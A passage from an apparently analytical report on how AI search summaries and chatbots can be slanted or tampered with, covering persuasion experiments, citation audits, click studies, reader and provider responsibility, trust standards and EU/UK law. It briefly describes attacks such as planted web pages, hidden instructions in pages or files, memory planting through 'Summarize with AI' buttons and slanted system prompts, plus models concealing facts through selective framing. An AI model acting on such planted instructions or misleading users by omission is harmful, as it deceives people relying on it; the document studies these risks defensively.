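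In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. That is encouraging for readers of summaries, because a provider could easily tell the resident that answers can be altered, even though nobody can tell her which one has been.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues found something similar for search engines in 2017. In their replication of the earlier experiments, a biased ranking shifted preferences by 39%. An alert that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to about 22%, and a more detailed alert to about 14%. These alerts identified a bias that the researchers had created, so they are less relevant to silent manipulation than a general warning is.

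Warnings have two drawbacks. People in an experiment read a warning just before they need it, but people who see the same line under every answer will probably stop reading it. A warning may also make accurate answers less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade people less when people think they are biased. In its experiment, some participants were told that a chatbot's training data might bias it against their own political side. A politician who dislikes accurate summaries could therefore make them less persuasive by accusing the assistant of bias, even if the accusation is false.

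### Why people who distrust AI are still influenced

Only a fifth of the public trusts news from chatbots, yet AI summaries changed people's opinions in every experiment covered here that compared them with no summary. The results differ partly because the surveys and the experiments include different people, and most people who distrust chatbot news never read any.

Some influence is also reasonable. In the water example, reading "passed" should raise the resident's belief from 0.50 to 0.63 even if she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone altered the summary. She could truthfully say that she doesn't trust the assistant and still change her mind a little.

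This can't easily explain the findings of Xu and colleagues, because their summaries only repeated what was on the page and so gave no new evidence to someone who had read all twelve results. But she might have drawn the inference from silence that Goldberg described, and decided that any harms the summary left out were minor. That inference depends on trusting the summary to be fair, and many of the same people would say in a survey that they don't.

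People's apparent inconsistency may come from answering two different questions. When surveyed about chatbots as a source of news, they may remember stories about invented court cases. When they read a particular answer about raw milk, it sounds sensible and has links, and they don't think of those stories. Nguyen described this gap between doubting a source in general and questioning a particular answer.

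Orchinik and Rand's results support this explanation. Their warning roughly halved the chatbot's influence without significantly reducing people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the influence didn't depend mainly on that trust. The warning seems more likely to have made people suspicious while they were reading. This would also explain why years of news coverage about AI's mistakes have protected readers so little.

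People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, because they can't observe what they would have thought otherwise. A participant who read the AI summary of the camera first has no memory of forming an opinion without it. When she ranks the sources afterwards, she may report which kind she approves of rather than which one influenced her, and most people approve of human reviewers more than of AI.

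Finally, convenience leads people to use sources they distrust. The Reuters Institute calls this "prioritising convenience over confidence" and finds it on social media too, where people keep getting news they consider unreliable. The resident may well trust the laboratory report more than her assistant, but that won't affect her opinion of the water unless she opens the report.

### What short experiments can't show

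In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, half the participants finished in under five minutes, including the time spent answering questions. The researchers measured attitudes immediately and did not contact anyone again, so an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation might have disappeared by the next morning or lasted for years.

Some evidence suggests that AI can change beliefs for longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which answered their particular reasons with facts. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. A two-sentence summary may have a less lasting effect, because it mostly gives people a conclusion rather than the arguments they could remember from a tailored discussion.

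Repeated exposure could make the effect much larger. Someone who reads ten summaries a day from an assistant with a consistent slant will read over 3,000 in a year, and small shifts might add up. The effect might also level off quickly, since the tenth summary on a subject may add little to the first. Experiments that show each person a single slanted summary can't distinguish between these possibilities.

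These studies also can't show how trust develops. Regular users trust AI answers more than other people do, in both the Reuters Institute's survey and the experiment by Li and Aral. If this is because good experiences build trust, an altered answer could do more harm after a year of accurate ones than on the first day, because by then the resident will have stopped checking. If it is because trusting people become regular users, time may make little difference. Long use could also make people more careful, as they learn which questions their assistant gets wrong. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to find out.

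Participants in experiments also differ from ordinary readers in what they have at stake. Nobody in the Amazon study had to live with the camera, and a parent who is worried about lead might read much more carefully than someone earning $2.50 for a survey. But participants know they are being studied and have to read what is on the screen, while the resident might glance at her answer while making dinner.

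Secretly slanting some users' summaries for a year and measuring what those users came to believe would settle most of these questions, but it would be hard to justify ethically, even on harmless topics. Providers could learn a good deal without deceiving anyone, for instance by randomly varying where summaries appear and occasionally surveying users who agree to take part. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run experiments on their own live services, and think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

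## What checking the sources reveals, and how much of it readers owe

Readers rarely notice a slanted summary on their own, but most summaries include links that anyone who doubts an answer can open. According to The Decoder, Google argues in a legal dispute over AI Overviews that people can simply verify the source. That defence works only if the cited pages support the answers, readers open those pages, and an altered answer looks wrong when compared with them.

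### What the citations are worth

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised the best-known audit, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which is now more than a year old. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about 3,000 news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common was sourcing, with 31% of answers giving no source, citing a page that didn't support the claim, or describing their sources in a way nobody could verify. In 14%, the significant problem was too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer.

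Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants combined. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which few ordinary users do, and they were in dispute over the use of that material with the companies they were grading. The answers date from May and June 2025, and assistants were already improving. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

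In May 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reported a larger test of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. About 15% cited a state-controlled foreign outlet, and over 45% cited a commercial source such as a retailer or consulting firm. AI judges graded the answers after Forum AI adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The most quoted result, that 90% of answers about the midterm elections failed, combines factual errors with partisan lean and poor sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

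Neither audit compared every claim with the page cited for it, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis did so in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages. It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned the point for 7.0% of all claims, and a cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the remaining unsupported claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

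The true rate may be lower because the researchers couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school closures had also changed by the time the researchers captured the pages.

The AI company Oumi found much worse figures when it tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* in late 2025 and again in early 2026. The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56% after Google moved to a newer model, even though the answers became more accurate. Unlike the one-in-nine figure, these percentages count whole answers. Counted that way, 58% of the overviews in the Washington University study contained at least one unsupported claim. For ordinary searches, then, most overviews contain something their sources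 don't support, even though most of the sentences do match.

The results for health are harder to reconcile. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. The Washington University team had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but in only 74 overviews for trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions that averaged 44 words and often described a patient's circumstances. They also used a stricter checking program, made by Oumi, and had to correct its results because it rejected many statements that human coders accepted. The resident's question is short but obscure, and answering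 it requires applying a rule to a table, so neither figure transfers to it easily.

Respectable links are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In Forum AI's test, Claude had the best average score for source quality but made factual errors in 41% of its answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully it reported them. In the health study, accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements.

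These audits also looked for claims that the sources don't support, but an altered summary may not contain any. The water answer that gives only the average and the limit would get a perfect score in the Washington University study. To catch the four missing taps, an auditor has to start from the report and work out what the summary should have included. The health study did something like this with marking schemes written by physicians, and the overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness. An answer of under 300 words can't cover everything a physician would mention, but the low score suggests that a deliberate omission would be hard to tell apart from the many accidental ones.

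### How often readers open the cited pages

Few readers compare a summary with its source. In March 2025, 900 American adults let Pew Research Center record their browsing for *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published that year. When a results page showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

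The difference might be due to the kinds of questions people ask, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds than for others. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data and found that the difference remained after they allowed for query length, query form and variation between people. They don't claim that the summaries caused it.

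An experiment provides better evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, a change that almost nobody noticed. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. With the overview, 72% of these searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% without it.

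In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8% and reported that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an overview, readers opened a cited page in about three of every hundred. That is more often than in the Pew data, which counted only the first three links in each summary. The participants all used desktop computers, though, and a phone may not show any sources until the reader taps for more.

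Chatbot users may check sources more often, but the evidence is the Reuters Institute's survey rather than records of their clicks. A low click rate also doesn't prove carelessness, because half of the searches in the Washington University study were about sport, and someone who wants last night's score has little reason to open a second page. How often people check an answer about lead is unknown.

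If the search figures apply, perhaps one to three in every hundred residents who read an overview about the water would open a cited page. A resident who catches a false sentence that way corrects only her own belief, unless she tells someone.

### What opening the page would expose

What a careful reader finds on the cited page depends on how someone altered the summary.

| Manipulation | What the reader finds on the cited page | What else could expose it |
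|---|---|---|
| False statement or misquotation | A contradiction, if she finds the passage | Searching the page for the exact words or number |
| Planted page | Text that matches the summary | Finding out who runs the site |
| Genuine but wrong document, such as last year's newsletter | Text that matches the summary | The date, and a search for a newer document |
| Omission | Support for every sentence | Reading the whole document and knowing what matters |
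| Biased choice of sources | Support for every sentence | Sources that the assistant didn't cite |
| Planted memory | Often nothing wrong | The assistant's list of stored memories |

Misquotations are the easiest errors to catch because readers can search the source for the exact words. In Forum AI's test, Claude attributed two quotes to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. Anyone who opened the NPR article could see that it attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A false number is almost as easy to catch if the link leads to the right page. Some statements have no link, though, and in the health study, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation.

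When a page has been planted, the reader has to ask who runs the site. NewsGuard's audit of partisan news sites found that summaries hardly ever include this information.

Opening the page can even make a summary that omits something more convincing. If the resident finds the average of 4 and the limit of 10 in the first paragraph of the report, she has confirmed everything she read in the summary and has a reason to stop before she reaches the table.

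A biased choice of sources is even harder to see, because the missing evidence isn't on the cited page. When Forum AI asked about liberals' views of gun regulations, Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, an ammunition retailer with a blog called the "Resistance Library". Better answers to the same question used polls by Pew and Gallup. A reader who opened the Ammo.com page might recognise the retailer's interest in the subject, but she would notice that the polls were missing only if she already knew about them.

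On Google, scrolling down to the ordinary results is an easy partial remedy. In the health study, the overviews did not cite 55.6% of the top five ordinary results, so scrolling down usually gives the reader some different pages. Those pages may also be slightly better. In the Washington University study, the first three ordinary results scored a little higher for credibility than the overview's sources, although the first page as a whole scored lower. But Google selects both the ordinary results and the overview's sources, so scrolling down gives little protection against manipulation by Google itself.

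Even a reader who finds an unsupported sentence can't tell whether it is an honest error or tampering, so she won't know how far to trust the next one.

### What other checks can add

Asking the same assistant again takes a few seconds, but the answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Four of the six got over 90% right. When the researchers added a subtly false detail to a question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. "How many taps were over the limit, and on which streets?" is therefore a better second question than "Why did all forty taps pass?", which assumes that they all did.

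A second assistant is more useful if it searches differently. Suzgun and colleagues found that retrieval failures, such as landing on the wrong page, caused over 70% of errors, and that different chatbots drew on noticeably different sources. Liu and colleagues studied ten platforms and likewise found that most cited many websites the others rarely or never used. Some platforms cited their owners' sites disproportionately often. About a quarter of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, went to websites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the baseline rate. This may be because a company finds its own pages easier to search, rather than because of deliberate favouritism, but it is still a good reason to choose a second assistant from a different company.

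A second assistant is little help in a data void. Readers can't tell from the links whether both assistants relied on the same pages, because assistants don't necessarily cite everything they read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what an assistant retrieved.

She can avoid retrieval by giving the assistant the document herself. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gave models summaries of relevant fact-checks by PolitiFact. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best combination scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. If the resident downloads the laboratory report and asks an assistant to list every reading over 10, neither a planted article nor the old newsletter can interfere, though a hidden instruction inside the file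 still could. She might as well read a forty-row table herself, but this method could save her a day on a 300-page document.

Checking stored memory takes about a minute. The resident can look through the list for entries she doesn't recognise, or repeat her question in a temporary chat that doesn't use memories. This detects nearly all planted memories, but no other kinds of tampering.

Finding out who runs a website takes more skill. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar sites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and judged it by its appearance. The fact-checkers quickly left to see what others had written about its owner, and they reached more accurate conclusions in less time. Their method depends on somebody having written about the owner, and NPR's reporters couldn't discover who was behind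 the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

Searching can also backfire. Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. A resident who searches for a planted article's main claim to check it may find the other nineteen planted articles.

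### Four grounds for assigning responsibility

Most checks reveal little, so it would be unfair to hold readers responsible for every altered summary they believe. Responsibility should depend on who controls the change, who can detect it, who can prevent it most easily and who gains from it.

Control matters most in deciding who is to blame. If the utility hides a sentence in its results page, the utility is to blame for that, and nothing the resident does afterwards shifts the blame to her. She controls her question, her assistant's stored memories and whether she passes the answer on.

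Someone who can detect a change has a reason to look for it, even if she had no part in making it. The resident can detect a false number by checking it against the correct table linked below it. But she can't see an edited system prompt, a page the provider has excluded, or the utility's hidden sentence, which the provider's software reads along with everything else.

The third ground comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a thousand residents ask about lead and each spends an hour worth $50 checking the answer, together they spend $50,000 worth of time finding the same four rows. The provider could instead have a program compare the answer with the table before showing it. The Washington University team did nearly 100,000 comparisons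 of this kind with a commercially available model, so the method is practical, though it wouldn't catch most omissions.

Those who gain from an arrangement should bear some of its risks. The utility gains from a reassuring falsehood. Google gains when people stay on its pages, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced clicks to outside websites without detectably changing clicks on advertisements. The reader gains time, which is a reason to ask something of her too. Her gain may be smaller than it seems, since participants who saw overviews rated their searches no better or easier than participants who didn't see them.

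If a provider's employee slants the system prompt, the provider is responsible on all four grounds. In the case of the hidden sentence, the utility controls the change and gains from it, while the provider is best placed to detect and prevent it. The reader bears more responsibility when a "Summarize with AI" button has planted a memory. The company behind the button is still to blame, but the reader can find and delete the memory in a minute once she knows such entries exist.

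Google's argument that people can verify the source holds only for errors that the source would reveal, and Google's own design makes such checking less common. People also don't necessarily assign blame based on who could have caught the error. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which 42% of British adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, though the source may have had no control over the summary.

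### Careful readers or a better environment

There is still a case for asking readers to be more vigilant. The resident knows whether she is idly curious or about to mix baby formula, and Google can't tell. Vigilance can also work, since Orchinik and Rand's short warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence. And if nobody opened the sources, a manipulator could put any falsehood above any link without risk. The philosopher Quassim Cassam argues in *Vices of the Mind* (2019) that traits such as gullibility and carelessness get in the way of knowledge, and that people can sometimes be criticised for them.

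Neil Levy thinks this emphasis is mistaken. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that many people who reject climate science or vaccines are responding reasonably to misleading signs of whom to trust. Like Hardwig, he thinks laypeople usually do best to defer to the right experts. But the signs of expertise have become unreliable because sham journals and industry-funded institutes imitate them, a problem Levy calls epistemic pollution. He would put more effort into cleaning up the information environment than into improving the people in it.

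Much of what researchers have found about AI summaries supports Levy. Lookalike newspapers and citations that don't support the claims above them are both pollution in his sense. Aslett and colleagues found that encouraging people to do their own research can leave them worse off. If only one visit in a hundred leads to a click on a cited source, doubling that rate through better education would still leave almost everyone unprotected.

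His argument is weaker where checking takes no expertise, as with the table of lead readings. A reader who opens the report defers to the right expert instead of relying on an intermediary that may have misreported her.

A provider that cleans up the environment by excluding planted pages can also hide honest ones, and someone outside the company has to notice if it does. Levy could reply that journalists and auditors should do this rather than ordinary readers, and that seems right for checking whether assistants are reliable in general. But an auditor is unlikely to test the answer about one town's water. If anyone compares that answer with the laboratory report, it will probably be a resident.

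### What other people may expect a reader to know

How much she should check also depends on who relies on her. Sanford Goldberg argues in *To the Best of Our Knowledge* (2018) that people are sometimes entitled to expect others to know things. Patients, for example, are entitled to expect their doctor to keep up with research on the drugs she prescribes. A doctor who misses a well-publicised finding that a drug is dangerous can't defend her belief in its safety by pointing out that all her evidence was favourable. For Goldberg, the evidence she should have had can undermine her justification.

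These expectations come from roles and relationships, so two people can believe the same altered summary and one can be more open to criticism for it. A resident who asks about lead out of curiosity has let nobody down by believing it. But parents may expect the manager of a nursery by the harbour to know whether the water is safe for their children, and the report was available to her. On Goldberg's view, the four readings she never looked at count against her belief in a way that they don't count against the resident's.

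Goldberg's account depends on what people are entitled to expect, and a bad habit doesn't remove that entitlement by becoming common. Parents would hardly accept that the manager relied on a two-sentence answer because other managers do. This weakens the objection that if almost nobody opens the sources behind a summary, perhaps nobody can reasonably expect anyone else to. The objection is stronger where no one has a role like the manager's, and a general duty to check everything would have little support there.

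Goldberg's view also fits with part of Levy's. Professionals who check what others rely on are a large part of a healthy information environment, and that environment protects people much less if those professionals start relying on the same summaries as everyone else.

### A duty that grows with the stakes

A reader's duty to check should therefore grow with the harm a mistake could do, including harm to other people. The earlier calculation of when opening the report is worthwhile included only the resident's own losses. Someone deciding for thirty children has to count the children's losses too, so she should check even when the risk is low enough for a merely curious reader to ignore. The duty is limited to checks that are practical and have some chance of revealing the problem.

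If the resident is just curious, she can read the summary and believe it tentatively without checking the report. If she wants to tell her neighbours that the water passed, she should either open the report first or say that she got the answer from an assistant. Mentioning the assistant takes no time and lets the neighbours know that they have only a summary to go on.

If she is mixing infant formula, more is at stake, because lead is especially harmful to babies. She should ask directly whether any tap exceeded the limit, open the laboratory report, check that it covers the right year and read the table down to the last row. If she does all this, she has met her obligation, even if she still misses a manipulation. The nursery manager should do the same, then telephone the laboratory or the utility's regulator if anything is unclear. She shouldn't treat a second chatbot's agreement as a substitute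 for the report.

Links may be missing when people need them most. In the health study, 17.6% of the overviews that answered the riskiest questions cited no source, compared with 6.4% for the least risky. A reader with a serious question and no link can look for the original document herself. If she can't find one, she should treat the matter as unsettled.

Even the full report may leave out the parent's street. She and the nursery manager can each have the water from their own kitchen tap tested. They will learn more about the water they are about to use from that test than from any summary, though it won't show whether the town met the legal limit last year.

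## What providers owe to the people who rely on them

Readers have to rely on the provider for most of their protection against altered summaries. The provider's responsibility for an alteration depends on how much control it had, how well it could detect the change, how easily it could have prevented it, and whether it gained from it. By these criteria, it is fully responsible for any slant that its own staff introduce. It is less responsible for a page that an outsider plants to distort summaries, but it is still better placed than readers to catch one, so it owes them reasonable care against outsiders, even though it can't promise to stop all of them.

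Providers also owe corrections to the people who rely on them. A provider often has the original conversation on file and could put a notice in it, whereas a newspaper prints a correction and hopes the right people see it. After the February 2025 change to Grok, for example, xAI could have notified users who had asked about misinformation that Grok had been ignoring some sources. Providers can't reach people who asked without an account. Unintentional mistakes are also too common to report one by one, so the duty makes most sense for deliberate changes and serious errors.

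Readers have only the provider's word that it does any of this, so somebody else has to be able to check.

### Two standards for a trustworthy assistant

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes a standard for AI systems that pursue knowledge with little supervision and affect what other people know. It asks for three properties in the assistant, as well as technical systems around it.

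- Demonstrable competence: the assistant meets agreed thresholds in each subject before release and keeps up with new information. It also judges whether a retrieved page deserves trust, and warns the user if something in the chain looks compromised.
- Falsifiability: an answer comes with enough of a record for someone to prove it wrong. The record covers the evidence, how the assistant vetted it, how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and what would overturn the conclusion.
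- Epistemically virtuous behaviour: the assistant avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. Only its behaviour counts, so the standard doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions.
- Provenance systems: signed credentials identify an assistant's developer, model version and main training data, and signed records show who made a piece of content and with what tools.

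Falsifiability, the requirement that a summary state what would make it wrong, would help the resident most. An assistant that met this requirement might write, "The water passed, judging by the average. This would be wrong if the limit applies to each tap." She would then know to check whether the limit applies to each tap.

But an altered model can also write a misleading record. Marchal and colleagues concede that models' explanations of their own reasoning are often rationalisations after the fact. A model trained to overlook the harbour could cite the right table and give a plausible reason for using the average. Credentials wouldn't expose this either. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that credentials show who generated something but don't guarantee that the source is trustworthy.

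The proposal comes from researchers at Google, and parts of it would constrain the company, which counts in its favour. Marchal and colleagues want public logs of significant model updates, and they want public stakeholders to decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine. Google was less welcoming when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted in early 2026 on similar rules for Google's AI summaries. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google replied that a third-party audit would be inefficient and disproportionate. The researchers weren't speaking for Google, so their proposal doesn't commit the company to these measures.

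In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (August 2026), Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt start from the philosophy of testimony and take a good source to be competent and attentive to its audience's needs. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. This focus on single outputs suits tampering, which may affect only one answer. They derive three conditions, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

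Epistemic humility requires the system to show where it is unreliable, suggest what users should do about it, and maintain the warning when they ask for confirmation. Epistemic access requires that users can check each claim against its evidence, see why the system chose its sources, and challenge the answer. Resistance to epistemic injustice requires the system not to discount people's knowledge, or their need for information, because of who they are.

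The answer about water that gives only the average and the limit would pass the first test of access, because the report supports both sentences. It might fail the second test if the resident could see that the assistant had retrieved the table and used only the average.

IatroBench, a test by Karnatak and colleagues, illustrates the third condition. It gave AI models the same clinical facts in a patient's question and in a physician's. The physician's version got more complete guidance across the five models compared. Two readers may therefore get different answers because of how they describe themselves, even if no one has tampered with anything. A standard AI judge also found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful, so a provider that relies on an AI judge to find harmful omissions could miss most of them.

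Declining to answer has drawbacks too. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant for development professionals, which declined 40–70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on. Users concluded that it wasn't very capable. With over 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to see a refusal as a judgement about the evidence.

Companies may refuse to reveal their sources or methods for commercial reasons. Karnatak and colleagues would then forbid them to present the system as trustworthy for high-stakes use unless they offer a substitute for disclosure, such as an outside audit, a way to contest answers or a summary of the evidence. This seems fair, since a provider could keep its ranking formula secret but would have to let someone test the results.

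### What particular measures would catch

| Measure | What it could expose or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | A slanted standing instruction | Slants from training or ranking, and instructions added only to some requests |
| Dated records of changes | When behaviour changed and which change to suspect | Changes the company leaves out, and planted pages |
| Separation of advertising | Payment by advertisers for better treatment in answers | The provider's own commercial slant, and advertisements inside outside tools' results |
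| Disclosure of source ownership | Partisan sites posing as local news | Anonymous owners, and hidden instructions on a genuine page |
| Outside audits on live accounts | Slants that affect many questions or whole groups of users | A change to one rarely asked question |
| Technical proof of the running model and prompt | A secret substitution of either | Planted pages, planted memories, and a loyalty trained into the approved model |

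Publishing the system prompt takes little effort, and it exposed the February 2025 change to Grok. Anthropic has published dated versions of the main prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. But a provider can also add text to the prompt for only some requests, as Anthropic's original safeguards on Fable 5 could. So a duty to publish should cover these additions as well as the main prompt.

A dated record of changes is most useful when it also covers training and ranking. If the resident's answer changed on Tuesday and the provider recorded excluding a group of sites on Monday, an investigator can start by checking whether the exclusion caused the change.

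Keeping advertising separate protects readers from advertisers' influence but not from the provider's own commercial interest. Disclosing ownership works only when the owner is known. A provider could easily add "run by a Republican-aligned group" beside a link, but it couldn't add a similar label for the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose owner is unknown.

Auditors should use real people's accounts, with permission, so that they can detect personalised slants. They would also do better to concentrate on questions whose answers somebody has a motive to alter, such as those about water quality in towns where the utility faces a lawsuit, than to pick questions at random. If someone has altered the answer to one question in every 100,000, an auditor who tests 10,000 random questions has less than a one-in-ten chance of hitting even one altered answer, and would still have to recognise it. Residents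 of those towns could also send in saved answers for an auditor to compare with the original reports.

Outsiders can't tell whether a live system uses the prompt its provider has published, but technical proof would let them check. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model and prompt, a short code that changes if even one character in either file changes. A security chip in the server then computes the fingerprint of what the server has loaded and signs the result. The user's device compares the two fingerprints and stops if they differ. The provider can keep the model secret because the fingerprint doesn't reveal it. Apple uses a related design for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests, so the idea is practical in at least one large service.

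The proof depends on the chip's maker and establishes only which model ran. If that model has a hidden loyalty, the check will still confirm that the published model is running. The proof doesn't cover the pages the model read unless the provider also records their fingerprints. With that record, an investigator could at least establish that the model had received the table of forty readings when it wrote about the average.

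### What providers promise in their own documents

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. The February 2025 version lists "concealment of relevant facts" as a form of steering. By late 2025, the document also committed OpenAI to more openness when the company significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for instance through system messages or because of local laws.

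Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about statements that are true but misleading. It tells Claude not to create false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings", which describes the answer about the average quite well. It also tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, except where Claude's own behaviour could harm the company.

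Both documents mainly set rules for the model, and each company can still change an answer in other ways. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not pass off a watered-down answer as its best work, yet Anthropic's original safeguards on Fable 5 did much the same thing. OpenAI's commitment about system messages is closer to what readers need because it binds the company.

Outsiders can test part of this. A researcher can give a model the laboratory report a hundred times and count how many of its summaries mention the harbour. But she can't conclude from that count that the model would treat every utility alike, or that nobody has added an instruction for one town.

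Providers' public promises matter even when nobody can verify them. A company that has publicly ruled out selective framing can hardly claim that it never vouched for the completeness of its answers. On an assurance view of testimony, the promise gives a deceived reader a stronger complaint. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

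### What the law requires

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: mark AI output in machine-readable form | Applies since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| UK publisher requirement for Google | In force since 3 December, except page-level controls, due on 3 March 2027 |
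| UK fair ranking requirement for Google | Adopted, but not in force until 17 December |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline for marking output from older systems. Companies that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

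The duty to tell people about AI is meant to help them avoid overreliance and adjust their trust, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines, which aren't binding, exclude tools that only find or rank existing content from the marking duty. They also exclude internal tools that extract data but "do not summarise it", which implies that summaries are normally covered. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. One prominent notice will usually do, though health and financial advice probably call for reminders.

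None of this would reveal tampering. An altered summary and an honest one carry the same notice and the same mark, because both come from an AI system. The guidelines also don't require providers to record where the content came from. They go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings. An agent should disclose the person it acts for. That could matter for sponsored agents, and an agent that secretly served someone else would plainly violate the spirit of this guidance.

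Another part of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A provider that deliberately hid lead readings from parents might well break this rule, but a regulator would have to discover it before acting. EU consumer law also bans paid search results that don't disclose the payment.

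The Digital Services Act offers more scrutiny, but only of the largest services. Once designated by the European Commission, search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public health, pay for yearly independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, and in 2024 it questioned Google and Microsoft about false answers from generative AI in their search engines. It is less clear how the law applies to standalone chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but the duties still depend on designation.

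The UK rules deal with AI summaries most directly. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026 requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content in its AI search features clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach that content. Google must also explain how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of those features. It must let publishers keep their pages out of the summaries, and may not penalise them in ordinary search for doing so.

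Google doesn't have to publish the measurements themselves. The CMA dropped its reference to factuality metrics, partly because readers couldn't compare Google's figures with those of rivals that didn't have to publish theirs. It also decided against an initial independent report on compliance. Google will report on its own compliance every six months in the first year and then annually, and the CMA can commission outside experts if it has concerns.

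Some publishers wanted a formal process for correcting misattributed content. The CMA refused because Google's index covers billions of websites, and noted that dissatisfied publishers could withdraw their pages. According to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must still explain how publishers can flag errors. Withdrawal is a poor remedy for readers. If the laboratory withdrew its report after a misquotation, the assistant might rely on the utility's newsletter instead. Page-level controls could also let the utility withhold one page of bad results while leaving its publicity available.

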